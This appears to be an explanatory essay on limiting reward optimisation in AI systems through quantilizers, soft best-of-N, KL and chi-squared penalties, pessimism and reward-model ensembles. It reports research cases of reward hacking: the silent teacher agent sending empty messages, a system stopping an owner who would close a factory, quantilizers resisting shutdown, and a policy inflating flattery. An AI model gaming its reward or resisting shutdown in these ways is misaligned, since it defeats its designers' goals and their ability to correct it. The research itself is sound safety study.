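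- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true goal also penalises trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimiser trapped the ball there.

Carey built the quantilizers by ranking recorded human attempts by the proxy and training networks to imitate the top fraction. The quantilizers achieved higher true reward than the optimisers in all three environments. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

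In theory, quantilizing should have worked best in Video Pinball. It is the only one of the three tests where Taylor's guarantee applies, because trapping the ball can only lower true value. But the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one from a limited sample. A small q also leaves little data to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. The tests support quantilizing over unrestricted optimisation of a bad proxy, but they give only weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

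### Softer selection in trained models

Developers who already use best-of-N selection can make it less strict without building a full quantilizer. *Soft best-of-N* draws N candidates and chooses one at random, with probability proportional to e^(β · score). At β = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. With under-responsive dynamics, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection, 48.7% when the top-scoring candidate was chosen, and 53.0% with soft selection at β = 16. Safety violations fell from 10.3% without selection to 7.8% with the top-scoring candidate and 5.2% with soft selection. Soft selection improved on the top-scoring candidate by a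 similar amount when the dynamics were over-responsive (β = 8), but by only about one percentage point when outputs were noisy (β = 2). Very soft selection (β = 0.5) lost most of the benefit of selecting.

The best setting differed by a factor of eight between conditions, so a developer has to find a suitable one for each use. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an algorithm for this, HedgeTune, and reports that such hedging reduced the exploitation of reward models in experiments with language models.

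Soft selection depends on the size of a score, whereas a quantilizer uses only its rank. In the 1-in-1,000 example, a faulty option has a weight of e^50 at β = 0.5, which far outweighs everything else in a batch of 100. Soft selection therefore picks a faulty option whenever one appears, just as ordinary best-of-N does. It works better when the mistaken scores are only slightly too high.

### Is the base distribution safe?

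All of a quantilizer's guarantees are relative to its base distribution. If people commit fraud in 2% of business decisions and fraud scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 may commit it in 40% of its own. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

Rare disasters are the hardest case because designers can't easily measure how often the base distribution produces them. If 1,000 recorded decisions contain no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to 30%. To keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 at this q, designers would need to show that the base rate is below 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 disaster-free records.

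In practice, the base distribution will often be a model trained to imitate people, which can misjudge how often people take rare actions. If it makes a harmful action ten times as likely as people do, a 0.01-quantilizer may choose that action 1,000 times as often as they would. But a very accurate imitator leaves a quantilizer little room to improve on the person. If the imitator predicts with 99% confidence what a person would do next, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 must still choose that action at least 90% of the time.

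A good base distribution does help with Armstrong's worry about handing control to a maximiser. Building a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do it if people almost never do. If 1 human plan in 100,000 involves building a maximiser, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most 1 time in 1,000.

### Many small choices

The limit of 1/q applies to a single choice. Suppose the factory's controller makes 20 weekly decisions, each drawn from the more productive half of what an ordinary manager might do that week. Each decision can make an action twice as likely as it would be with the manager, so a particular series of 20 actions can become 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. An ordinary manager sometimes borrows a little to buy sand, and almost none would do so 20 weeks running, but the controller might.

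To keep the limit for the whole series at 100, the controller would need a q of about 0.79 each week, which means discarding only the worst fifth of the options. It could instead quantilize over 20-week plans, so that the limit covers the whole plan. But the designers would then need a trustworthy distribution over long plans, and they have far fewer examples of those.

The limits don't multiply if each week's hidden cost depends only on that week's decision and the decisions don't change later circumstances. With q = 0.5, the total expected cost is then at most twice the base level, however many weeks pass. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses this kind of assumption to extend quantilizing to Markov decision processes, in which an action's effects depend only on the current state, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. The assumption is reasonable for scrap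 glass but not for debt, where the harm from a twentieth loan depends on the nineteen before it.

### Is it just a weak optimiser?

One critic compared a quantilizer to a perfect optimiser that can send only a short message. Suppose a random number generator draws a numbered list of strategies from the base distribution. A strategy from the top fraction q appears after about 1/q entries on average, and giving its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. An optimiser limited to that many bits, plus a fixed number to describe the generator, can therefore score about as well as the quantilizer. The critic concluded that quantilizing offers nothing beyond restricting a system's output, a method that researchers at MIRI had already found unsatisfactory.

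The comparison shows how little selection a quantilizer does, but equal scores don't imply equal safety. If a short message would start a harmful process that scores very highly, the limited optimiser sends it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 starts the same process at most 100 times as often as the base distribution would, which is at most once in 10,000 choices if the base rate is one in a million. The two are equally dangerous only if the base distribution favours whatever a short message can describe, as a random choice among computer programs might but a distribution based on human behaviour need not.

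### Modest goals that still cause conflict

A system can come into conflict with people without maximising anything. If its target is exactly 95,000 bottles and the owner plans to close the factory, it can't reach the target unless it stops him. The same reasoning applies to satisficers. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer's method allows a target for the probability of success, which weakens the incentive to interfere, since a system that aims to succeed 90% of the time gains nothing by removing the last few risks. But if the owner is very likely to close the factory, even that target gives the system a reason to stop him.

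*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules that tend to keep options open under most goals. A quantilizer might choose among 11 final outcomes, one in which it is switched off and ten that require it to stay on. If the base distribution gives each outcome equal probability and the goal ranks them in random order, the quantilizer accepts being switched off only 1 time in 11 on average, whatever the value of q.

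That result depends on a base distribution that weights all the outcomes equally. If the designers instead base it on records of human operators who shut down when asked in 999 cases out of 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 refuses at most 1% of the time.

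## Keeping the system close to a trusted policy

A quantilizer limits how much likelier each single option can become. Developers of language models have more often limited the average change, by charging the policy for its distance from the base policy. They train the policy π to maximise

E[score] − β · D(π ‖ π₀),

where the score comes from the reward model, D is the KL divergence from the base policy π₀, and β is the price of each nat. Goldilocks' law, described earlier, concerned the same objective with λ = 1/β. In October 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with such a penalty. That describes the systems of its time and is no evidence about the training recipes of 2025 and 2026.

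The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(score/β) / Z(x).

It multiplies the base probability of each response by e^(score/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At β = 1, if one response scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. At β = 0.5, the ratio is multiplied by about 55.

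According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. People typically compare responses from the base policy, so its usual responses roughly make up the supported region. If the new policy gives similar responses about as often, the reward model's scores should stay about as reliable as they were in testing.

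KL divergence is well suited to this in one respect, which is that it is large when a policy consistently takes actions the base policy rarely takes. If the base policy takes some action one time in a million, a policy that always takes it has a divergence of at least 13.8 nats from the base policy. If the base policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite for any policy that sometimes does.

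But a policy can occasionally take an action that is very rare under the trusted policy without greatly increasing the KL divergence between them. Making the action 10,000 times as common, from one in a million to one in a hundred, adds only 0.08 nats. The increase is small because the logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, and it is weighted by the action's new probability of 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the action's frequency to at most one in 10,000.

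### Large rewards at almost no cost

Kwa and his co-authors proved that this weakness can make the penalty fail entirely. If the base policy's scores have a heavy tail, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

Their construction raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, without changing the relative frequencies of outcomes on each side of the threshold. The expected score rises by roughly c or more however high t is, because the policy scores at least t with probability c/t. The table shows how far this moves the policy from the base policy when c = 10. The third column is for a heavy-tailed base policy, which scores above t with probability t^−3, and the last is for a light-tailed one, where that probability is e^−t.

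| Threshold t | Chance of a score above t | KL cost with the heavy tail (nats) | KL cost with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, every row raises the expected score from 1.5 to about 16, and the divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The policy can also reach a much higher expected score while its divergence stays small. If it exceeds a score of a million one time in 1,000, its expected score is about 1,500 and its divergence is only 0.03 nats. With the light tail, extreme scores become rarer so quickly that raising the threshold does not reduce the divergence.

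True value need not improve at all. The policy in the last row behaves exactly like the base policy 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its average true value is almost the same unless the remaining response is extraordinarily good or bad. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value has a light tail, the policy's average true value approaches the base policy's as the divergence goes to zero. They call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but in this theorem the catastrophe is that true value doesn't improve despite an enormous reward. Average true value would fall far below the base policy's only if the rare high-scoring responses were enormously harmful.

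The result also applies to language models that write one token at a time, as long as the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not require the error to be independent of true value.

The penalty works when true value and error are independent and both have light tails. Suppose each has a standard normal distribution and the score is their sum. The best policy for a given β then has average true value 1/β, average error 1/β and divergence 1/β². Halving β from 1 to 0.5 doubles the true value from 1 to 2 and raises the divergence from 1 nat to 4. Half of every gain in score is error, but true value keeps growing as the developer lowers β. Kwa and colleagues prove this more generally for unbounded true values.

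### Would training find the bad policy?

The heavy-tail theorem shows that some policies have huge rewards and no gain in value, but training might not find them. Other policies also do well. With an unbounded heavy tail, the average of e^(score/β) is infinite for every β, so the formula for the best policy no longer gives one, and for any policy there is another that beats it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, and then true value might grow too.

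They are more worried about training to a fixed KL budget, which some developers do by adjusting β during training. In their toy model, a policy can change three things: the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. Once the errors it exploits are very large, exploiting them slightly more often raises the expected score more than any improvement in quality. The policy should therefore stop using its KL budget to improve quality. They do not prove that actual training behaves this way.

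Capping the reward would rule out the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent's actual profits have a heavy tail, and if its reward stops falling at some maximum loss, the agent has no incentive to avoid losing ten times as much.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences that a chat model wrote. The smaller model's scores on random text and the larger model's scores on the chat model's text looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous.

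They also searched directly for high-scoring text, because random samples give little information about extremes. The best text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in expected reward, whereas the theorem describes policies that gain a lot of reward with little divergence.

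This is mildly reassuring about two small models from before 2025. No search can cover all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light tail in the total score suggests but does not prove a light tail in the error.

It also leaves a puzzle, because Gao and his co-authors saw true value fall as they optimised against their reward models. If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, that should not happen. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors depend on true value. Even a mild-looking dependence can be enough. Suppose true value is standard normal, and the proxy is exactly right except on options worth between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a variance of 4. The noise averages zero at every level of true value and has a light tail. But an option with a score of 6 is far more likely to be a mediocre one with a lucky error than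 one that is really worth 6. However hard the system selects, average true value levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the noisy options those worth nearly 1 need the least luck.)

### A copy of a trusted person

So far we have assumed that the base policy is trustworthy. In practice it is usually a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to such a model is a much weaker constraint than staying close to the people it imitates.

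Suppose a control room has a button that the trusted operator never presses. The operator's records can't establish this with certainty, so an imitator trained on them gives the button a probability of 1 in 1,000. The operator's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operator, because it sometimes presses a button the operator never presses.

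Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator that is close to a person and still be far from the person. Training penalises the imitator heavily for ruling out something the person does, but hardly at all for leaving some probability on things the person would never do, which an optimiser can then exploit. If the imitator has a 0.1% chance of pressing a button that the person would never press, an optimiser limited to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from the imitator could press it nearly 4% of the time, and one allowed 6.9 nats could press it every time.

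More data would shrink the button's probability if the operator passed it every day. Situations with no precedent in the records are harder. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable way that the person might behave and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. Suppose one program behaves as the operator always has. A second does the same until some event that has not yet happened, and from then on does whatever maximises reward. Both programs predict the records equally well, so the ratio of the second's probability to the first's stays at its prior value, which is 2 to the power of minus the second program's extra length in bits.

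If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the imitator still gives the second program about a billionth of the first one's probability. A reward-maximising agent can therefore follow the second program from the event onwards with a total divergence from the imitator of at most 30 bits, or 21 nats. That total covers the rest of the agent's life, so over a million actions it averages at most about 0.00002 nats per action.

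Their theorem generalises this. After any unprecedented event, some policy comes as close as we like to the highest achievable reward, with a KL divergence that depends mainly on the length of a description of the event, the reward and the level of reward sought. This bound would be the same even if the humans in the records were perfectly safe. Longer records help only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

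The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, since it would have to consider every program. It also doesn't show that harm would follow. That conclusion depends on the further assumption that nearly maximal reward would require something dangerous, such as taking control of the reward. But the flaw comes from careful reasoning in general, because an imitator that represents its uncertainty accurately would be unsure what the person would do in a new situation.

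Replacing KL divergence with *total variation distance*, another common measure, can make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 allows a policy to move 10% of its probability to whichever outcome scores highest, even if a perfectly trustworthy base policy would never produce that outcome.

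### The silent teacher

To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the teacher's base policy. After each reply, a second model rated how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers limited the agent's divergence from the base policy to a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, because they found a fixed penalty per nat hard to tune.

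When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each. Shorter turns also left room for more turns, so the teacher stopped leaving blank lines between them. Nearly all of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a conversation consists of empty messages, the base model predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably.

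Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. An agent within 10 nats of the original model can always show a behaviour that the original model shows with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 human teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If so, the agent was within 10 nats of the original model but further from the humans that model imitates, though they did not measure the distance to the humans.

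Longer conversations gave the agent more time to benefit from the same divergence from the trusted policy. For a given total divergence budget, empty turns were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20 nats, even though the divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitored only the divergence per token would think the longer conversations were safer.

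The experiment supports the part of the theory about imitators and simple behaviour, since silence is simple. It doesn't test the theory's prediction that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple because it maximises reward. The harm in the experiment was also mild. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it, and asks for help when those models' predictions differ.

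### Where small changes lead

Even with a perfect copy of the trusted person, a penalty based only on actions can still miss the combined effect of small changes, which add up as they did over the factory controller's 20 weekly decisions. Suppose an insulin pump raises or lowers a patient's dose by one small step each hour, and the base policy does each half the time. A new policy lowers it 60% of the time. Its divergence is 0.02 nats per step, which looks harmless. After 1,000 hours, the new policy has about an even chance of having made at least 200 more downward steps than upward ones, compared with less than one in a billion under the base policy.

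Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore apply the penalty to the policy's visit counts, which include both the states it reaches and the actions it takes. A pump that leaves the patient at dangerous glucose levels most of the time has very different visit counts from one that doesn't, even if their hourly decisions are similar. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

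For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two penalties are the same, because the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives. They differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its earlier actions then affect its later inputs. Switching to visit counts does not fix the weakness that Kwa and colleagues found, which affects KL divergence between any two distributions.

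### Charging for the ratio instead of its logarithm

Laidlaw and his co-authors also replace KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[ π/π₀ − 1 ], averaged over what the new policy does.

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the trusted policy, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 100.

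If a quantity has a finite standard deviation under the base policy, the new policy can change its average by at most that standard deviation times √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. This limit holds even if the quantity is unknown, so it also applies to the change in a proxy's average hidden error.

Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each reward in standard deviations. Then Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

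gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². The last term is the most the remainder could have contributed to the gain.

Suppose the proxy is normally distributed with r = 0.8, and a system keeps the half of the base policy's options that score highest. The chi-squared divergence is 1 and the proxy gains 0.80. Error could account for at most 0.60 of that, so true reward gains at least (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8 = 0.25. If the system keeps only the top tenth, the divergence is 9 and the proxy gains 1.75. Error could now account for as much as 1.80, so the theorem no longer guarantees any gain in true reward. With r = 0.95, keeping the top tenth guarantees a gain of 0.86, but keeping only the top hundredth guarantees none. True reward may still rise where there is no guarantee.

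In some environments the guarantee never becomes positive, even though a policy exists that improves both the proxy and the true reward. A system that follows the bound strictly then stays with the base policy. It avoids doing worse, but the designers gain nothing from the optimisation.

The guarantee also requires a reliable estimate of r, which can be hard to get. In the earlier example, 1 option in 1,000 scores 100 but is worth −10, and all the others have exactly the right score. The correlation between score and true value is zero, because the rare faulty options cancel out the agreement among the rest, so the theorem gives no guarantee. But a developer who checks 100 random options will probably find no faulty ones and measure a correlation of 1.

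If the faulty options score 10 instead of 100, the correlation rises to 0.82 and we can compare the penalties. With each penalty at its best strength, the average true value is 0.13 for KL and 1.03 for chi-squared. The KL penalty does badly because it multiplies probabilities by e^(score/β), so only a very strong penalty keeps the faulty options rare. A quantilizer still achieves 1.9, because the ranking has hardly changed.

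Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations where optimising the proxy alone does serious damage. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, and the unrestricted policy made cars wait indefinitely on the slip roads so that the motorway flowed freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visit counts | Chi-squared on visit counts |
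|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The change to visit counts made the larger difference for blood glucose, as the insulin pump example suggests. In an experiment with a language model, where visit counts make no difference, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a gap smaller than the spread between runs.

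These figures come from the best of several penalty strengths, chosen by true reward, which a developer could not normally observe. The visit counts have no simple formula, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate the divergence, and the theorem doesn't cover that network's errors. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

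### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) arrived at the chi-squared penalty by studying a different problem in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They consider a developer who has a fixed set of human comparisons and can't collect more, so the reward model is accurate on responses the base policy often gives but may be wrong elsewhere.

Suppose the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on responses from the base policy π₀ is 0.1. For a new policy π, let C be the average of π/π₀ over π's own responses. The reward model's average error on those responses is then at most about 0.1√C, which is 0.2 at C = 4 and 1 at C = 100. Up to a constant, C is the chi-squared divergence, so the chi-squared penalty increases with this bound on the error.

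The chi-squared penalty also limits how much likelier any response can become. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. Under Huang and colleagues' penalty, which adds the KL and chi-squared divergences, the limit is about 11 times.

In one of their examples, the base policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time and a worthless one nearly all the rest of the time. It also has two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Suppose each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, the developer's 10,000 comparisons happen to include neither, and the reward model gets their values the wrong way round. With β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare answer 69% of the time. The policy with the combined penalty gives it about 0.05% of the time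 and almost always gives the decent answer. Raising β to 0.1 reduces the KL-penalised policy's mistakes to about 1.5%, so the KL penalty can work here, but the developer has to know which β is safe.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, their method finds a policy nearly as good as any policy that the comparisons cover well. The number of comparisons needed grows with C for that well-covered policy, and poor coverage of other policies doesn't matter. The theorem assumes that human choices follow a standard formula based on a hidden reward, that this reward is bounded, and that the network can represent the ideal penalised policy. It also treats the hidden reward as true value, so it offers no protection where people consistently misjudge value. If preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, no method can give this kind of guarantee.

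They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise posts, and another language model compared its summaries with a baseline. At a standard setting, there was no real difference between the new method, which won 56.5% of comparisons, and its KL-based counterpart, which won 55.8%. After four passes through the data instead of one, the figures fell to 48.0% and 38.0%. With a penalty ten times weaker, the new method still won about half its comparisons, while the KL-based one won 15% after one pass and 0.5% after four. The chi-squared penalty did not noticeably improve the best result, but it greatly reduced the drop in performance from a badly chosen setting.

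### When closeness is a fair stand-in for support

The penalty depends on what the base policy often does, while the supported region depends on what people have checked. The penalty can therefore be small outside the supported region or large inside it.

Suppose the base policy flatters the user in 30% of its answers, and the people who compare answers slightly overrate flattery. The reward model learns to give flattering answers an extra point. With β = 0.5, the penalised policy flatters 76% of the time, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.45 nats. Because the base policy already flatters often, limiting the distance from it does little to reduce the flattery, and better checking would do more.

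Keeping a system close to a trusted policy is most reliable for tasks like drafting short replies to customers. Developers can sample thousands of replies from the base policy and have careful people judge them. Each reply is a separate task, so small changes don't accumulate, and a person reads it before it goes out, so a rare bad one does little damage. An agent that runs for weeks with access to tools has none of these advantages. Its imitation of people is least reliable in unusual situations, and one action in 100,000 may be enough to cause a disaster. A chi-squared penalty on the states it visits would be a better limit than a KL penalty on each token, but the designers would still have to know how often the base policy itself causes disasters.

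The opposite error is to exclude something that is well supported. If the base policy finds a correct proof of some theorem once in a million attempts, a policy that always writes that proof has a divergence of 13.8 nats, more than the silent teacher's smaller budget. A proof checker can confirm every line, so the score is highly trustworthy. The penalty still applies in full, because it depends on how unusual the proof is and not on how certain we are that it is right.

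## Acting cautiously where the value estimate is uncertain

The example of the rare but checkable proof suggests another way to draw the boundary. A system can estimate how reliable each option's score is and penalise options whose scores are uncertain. A proof that a checker has confirmed is then not penalised for being unusual.

This approach is called *pessimism*. The system considers every value function that fits the evidence reasonably well and calculates how each policy would do under the least favourable one. It then picks the policy whose worst case is best:

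choose π to maximise the minimum, over plausible value functions V, of E[V].

Suppose three value functions fit the bottle factory's accounts equally well. They assign the same value to last month's plan but different values to plans the owner has never tried.

| Plan | Every bottle sells | Demand levels off | Demand levels off and the bank calls in loans | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
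| Repeat last month | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Add one shift | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Mortgage the building for sand | 40 | 5 | −20 | 8.3 | −20 |

A controller that maximises the average of the three value functions mortgages the building. A pessimistic controller, which maximises the worst case across them, adds a shift. The extra shift is new, but it scores higher than last month's plan on all three functions. It is worth at least 6 if one of the three is correct, but this guarantee fails if none is. Pessimism therefore depends on realisability, as the Bayesian remedy did.

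A designer could respond by adding more value functions, but each addition can lower a plan's worst case and never raise it. Suppose a fourth value function accounts for accidents when workers are tired and rates the extra shift at −3. The controller then goes back to last month's plan. For any change, an imaginative designer can find a value function that rates it badly.

### A stated objective as evidence

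*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives the set of plausible value functions from the objective the designer wrote down. It treats this objective as evidence of what the designer wants, but only in the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours dirt over grass. The robot then encounters lava. She did not design the reward with lava in mind, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight into it.

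*Inverse reward design* assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. The probability of a stated reward, given a true reward w, is proportional to

exp(β × average true reward, under w, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training).

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. There was no lava in training, so a reward that penalises lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. Alice's choice therefore provides no evidence about which she meant.

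Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the route through one square of lava takes 6 steps and the route around it takes 10. The robot considers lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through it, for an expected total of −6 instead of −10. The worst case is −16 for the lava route and −10 for the detour, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around.

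Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The pessimistic robot entered lava less often than one that followed the stated reward literally. When one sensor's readings matched grass and another's matched the target, the robot went instead to a target that matched on both. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so Alice could have meant the robot to rely on either.

In a harder test, the robot had no separate signal for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided lava when the stated reward was a simple function of those numbers. Every method did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and then attached the reward to the label. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, and the labelling removed much of the evidence that the square was unfamiliar.

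Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid good ones, such as "a giant pot of gold". They expect the method to need follow-up questions to the designer. It requires a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, for example, probably no linear function of those values would match what Alice wants.

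### Several reward models instead of one

For language models, researchers have approximated the set of plausible value functions with an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. If the models give a response similar scores, the system relies on them. Otherwise, it lowers the response's score.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

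- the mean of the scores;
- the lowest score;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose five models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and all give another response 3. The first response has the higher mean, 4 to 3, but the second has the higher minimum, 3 to 2. With λ = 0.5, the variance of 16 reduces the first response's score to −4, so the second also wins under the variance penalty. If the 12 is one model's mistake, ranking by the mean alone selects the wrong response, while the other two rules select the right one.

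The experiment followed the design of Gao and his co-authors, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-N selection, they saw no overoptimisation with the two cautious rules, even at 12,500 draws, but the mean did overoptimise when labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

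Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

These results show that ensembles can remove errors that differ between models. Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same data from the same pretrained starting point, varying only the random seed for the last stage of training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles generalise better if their members also differ in pretraining. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of response.

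Adding models to an ensemble doesn't help with an error they all share. Suppose each of five models independently overrates 1% of bad options. All five would then overrate only 1 bad option in 10 billion. But if they also share a flaw that makes them all overrate 1 option in 10,000, a search through 1,000 options has about a 10% chance of finding such an option, and a search through 100,000 almost certainly will. The ensemble gives this option a high score with no sign of disagreement.

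Shared data is one source of such errors. If raters favour flattery, as in the earlier example, every model that learns from their choices will tend to favour it too. To discover the mistake, a designer would need judgements from people without this bias, or a test of something other than approval.

### Pessimism in selection and training

More recent work builds pessimism into the choice of responses or into the reward model itself. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first worked out why best-of-N selection gets worse as N grows. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses, and let C measure how far a good comparison policy departs from the base policy. It is the average of π/π₀ over the comparison policy's responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and a logarithm, best-of-N falls short of the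 comparison policy by at most

C/N + ε · √N.

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk of picking a response that the reward model overrates, and it grows with N. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the total is smallest near N = 160, where it is 0.19. By N = 10,000 it has risen to 1, which guarantees nothing.

A pessimistic estimate can give better results. As explained earlier, the reward model's average error on a new policy's responses is at most ε · √C, where C is now the average of π/π₀ over those responses. In the worst case, the policy's true value is therefore its expected score minus ε · √C. Since C grows with the chi-squared divergence, the chi-squared penalty is a form of pessimism. It suits a designer who knows how large the errors are on average but not where they are.

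Huang and colleagues apply this penalty when choosing a response, without further training. Their algorithm draws N responses and gives each a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. It sets λ so that the weights average 1, then picks a response with probability roughly proportional to its weight.

Suppose 1 response in 100 scores 1 and the rest score 0.5. Best-of-N returns one of the responses that score 1 63% of the time at N = 100 and practically always at N = 1,000. With β = 0.1, the pessimistic algorithm picks one only about 6% of the time, however many responses it draws. This is a sensible precaution if the high scores are mistakes, but if they are correct, the algorithm usually passes over the better responses.

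Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm, with a suitable β, achieves the best guarantee possible from this information, up to constants and given enough draws. If the reward model becomes eight times as accurate, the bound on the algorithm's shortfall falls to an eighth, while the bound for best-of-N with the ideal N generally falls only to a quarter. But the ideal β depends on ε and C, which a designer may not know.

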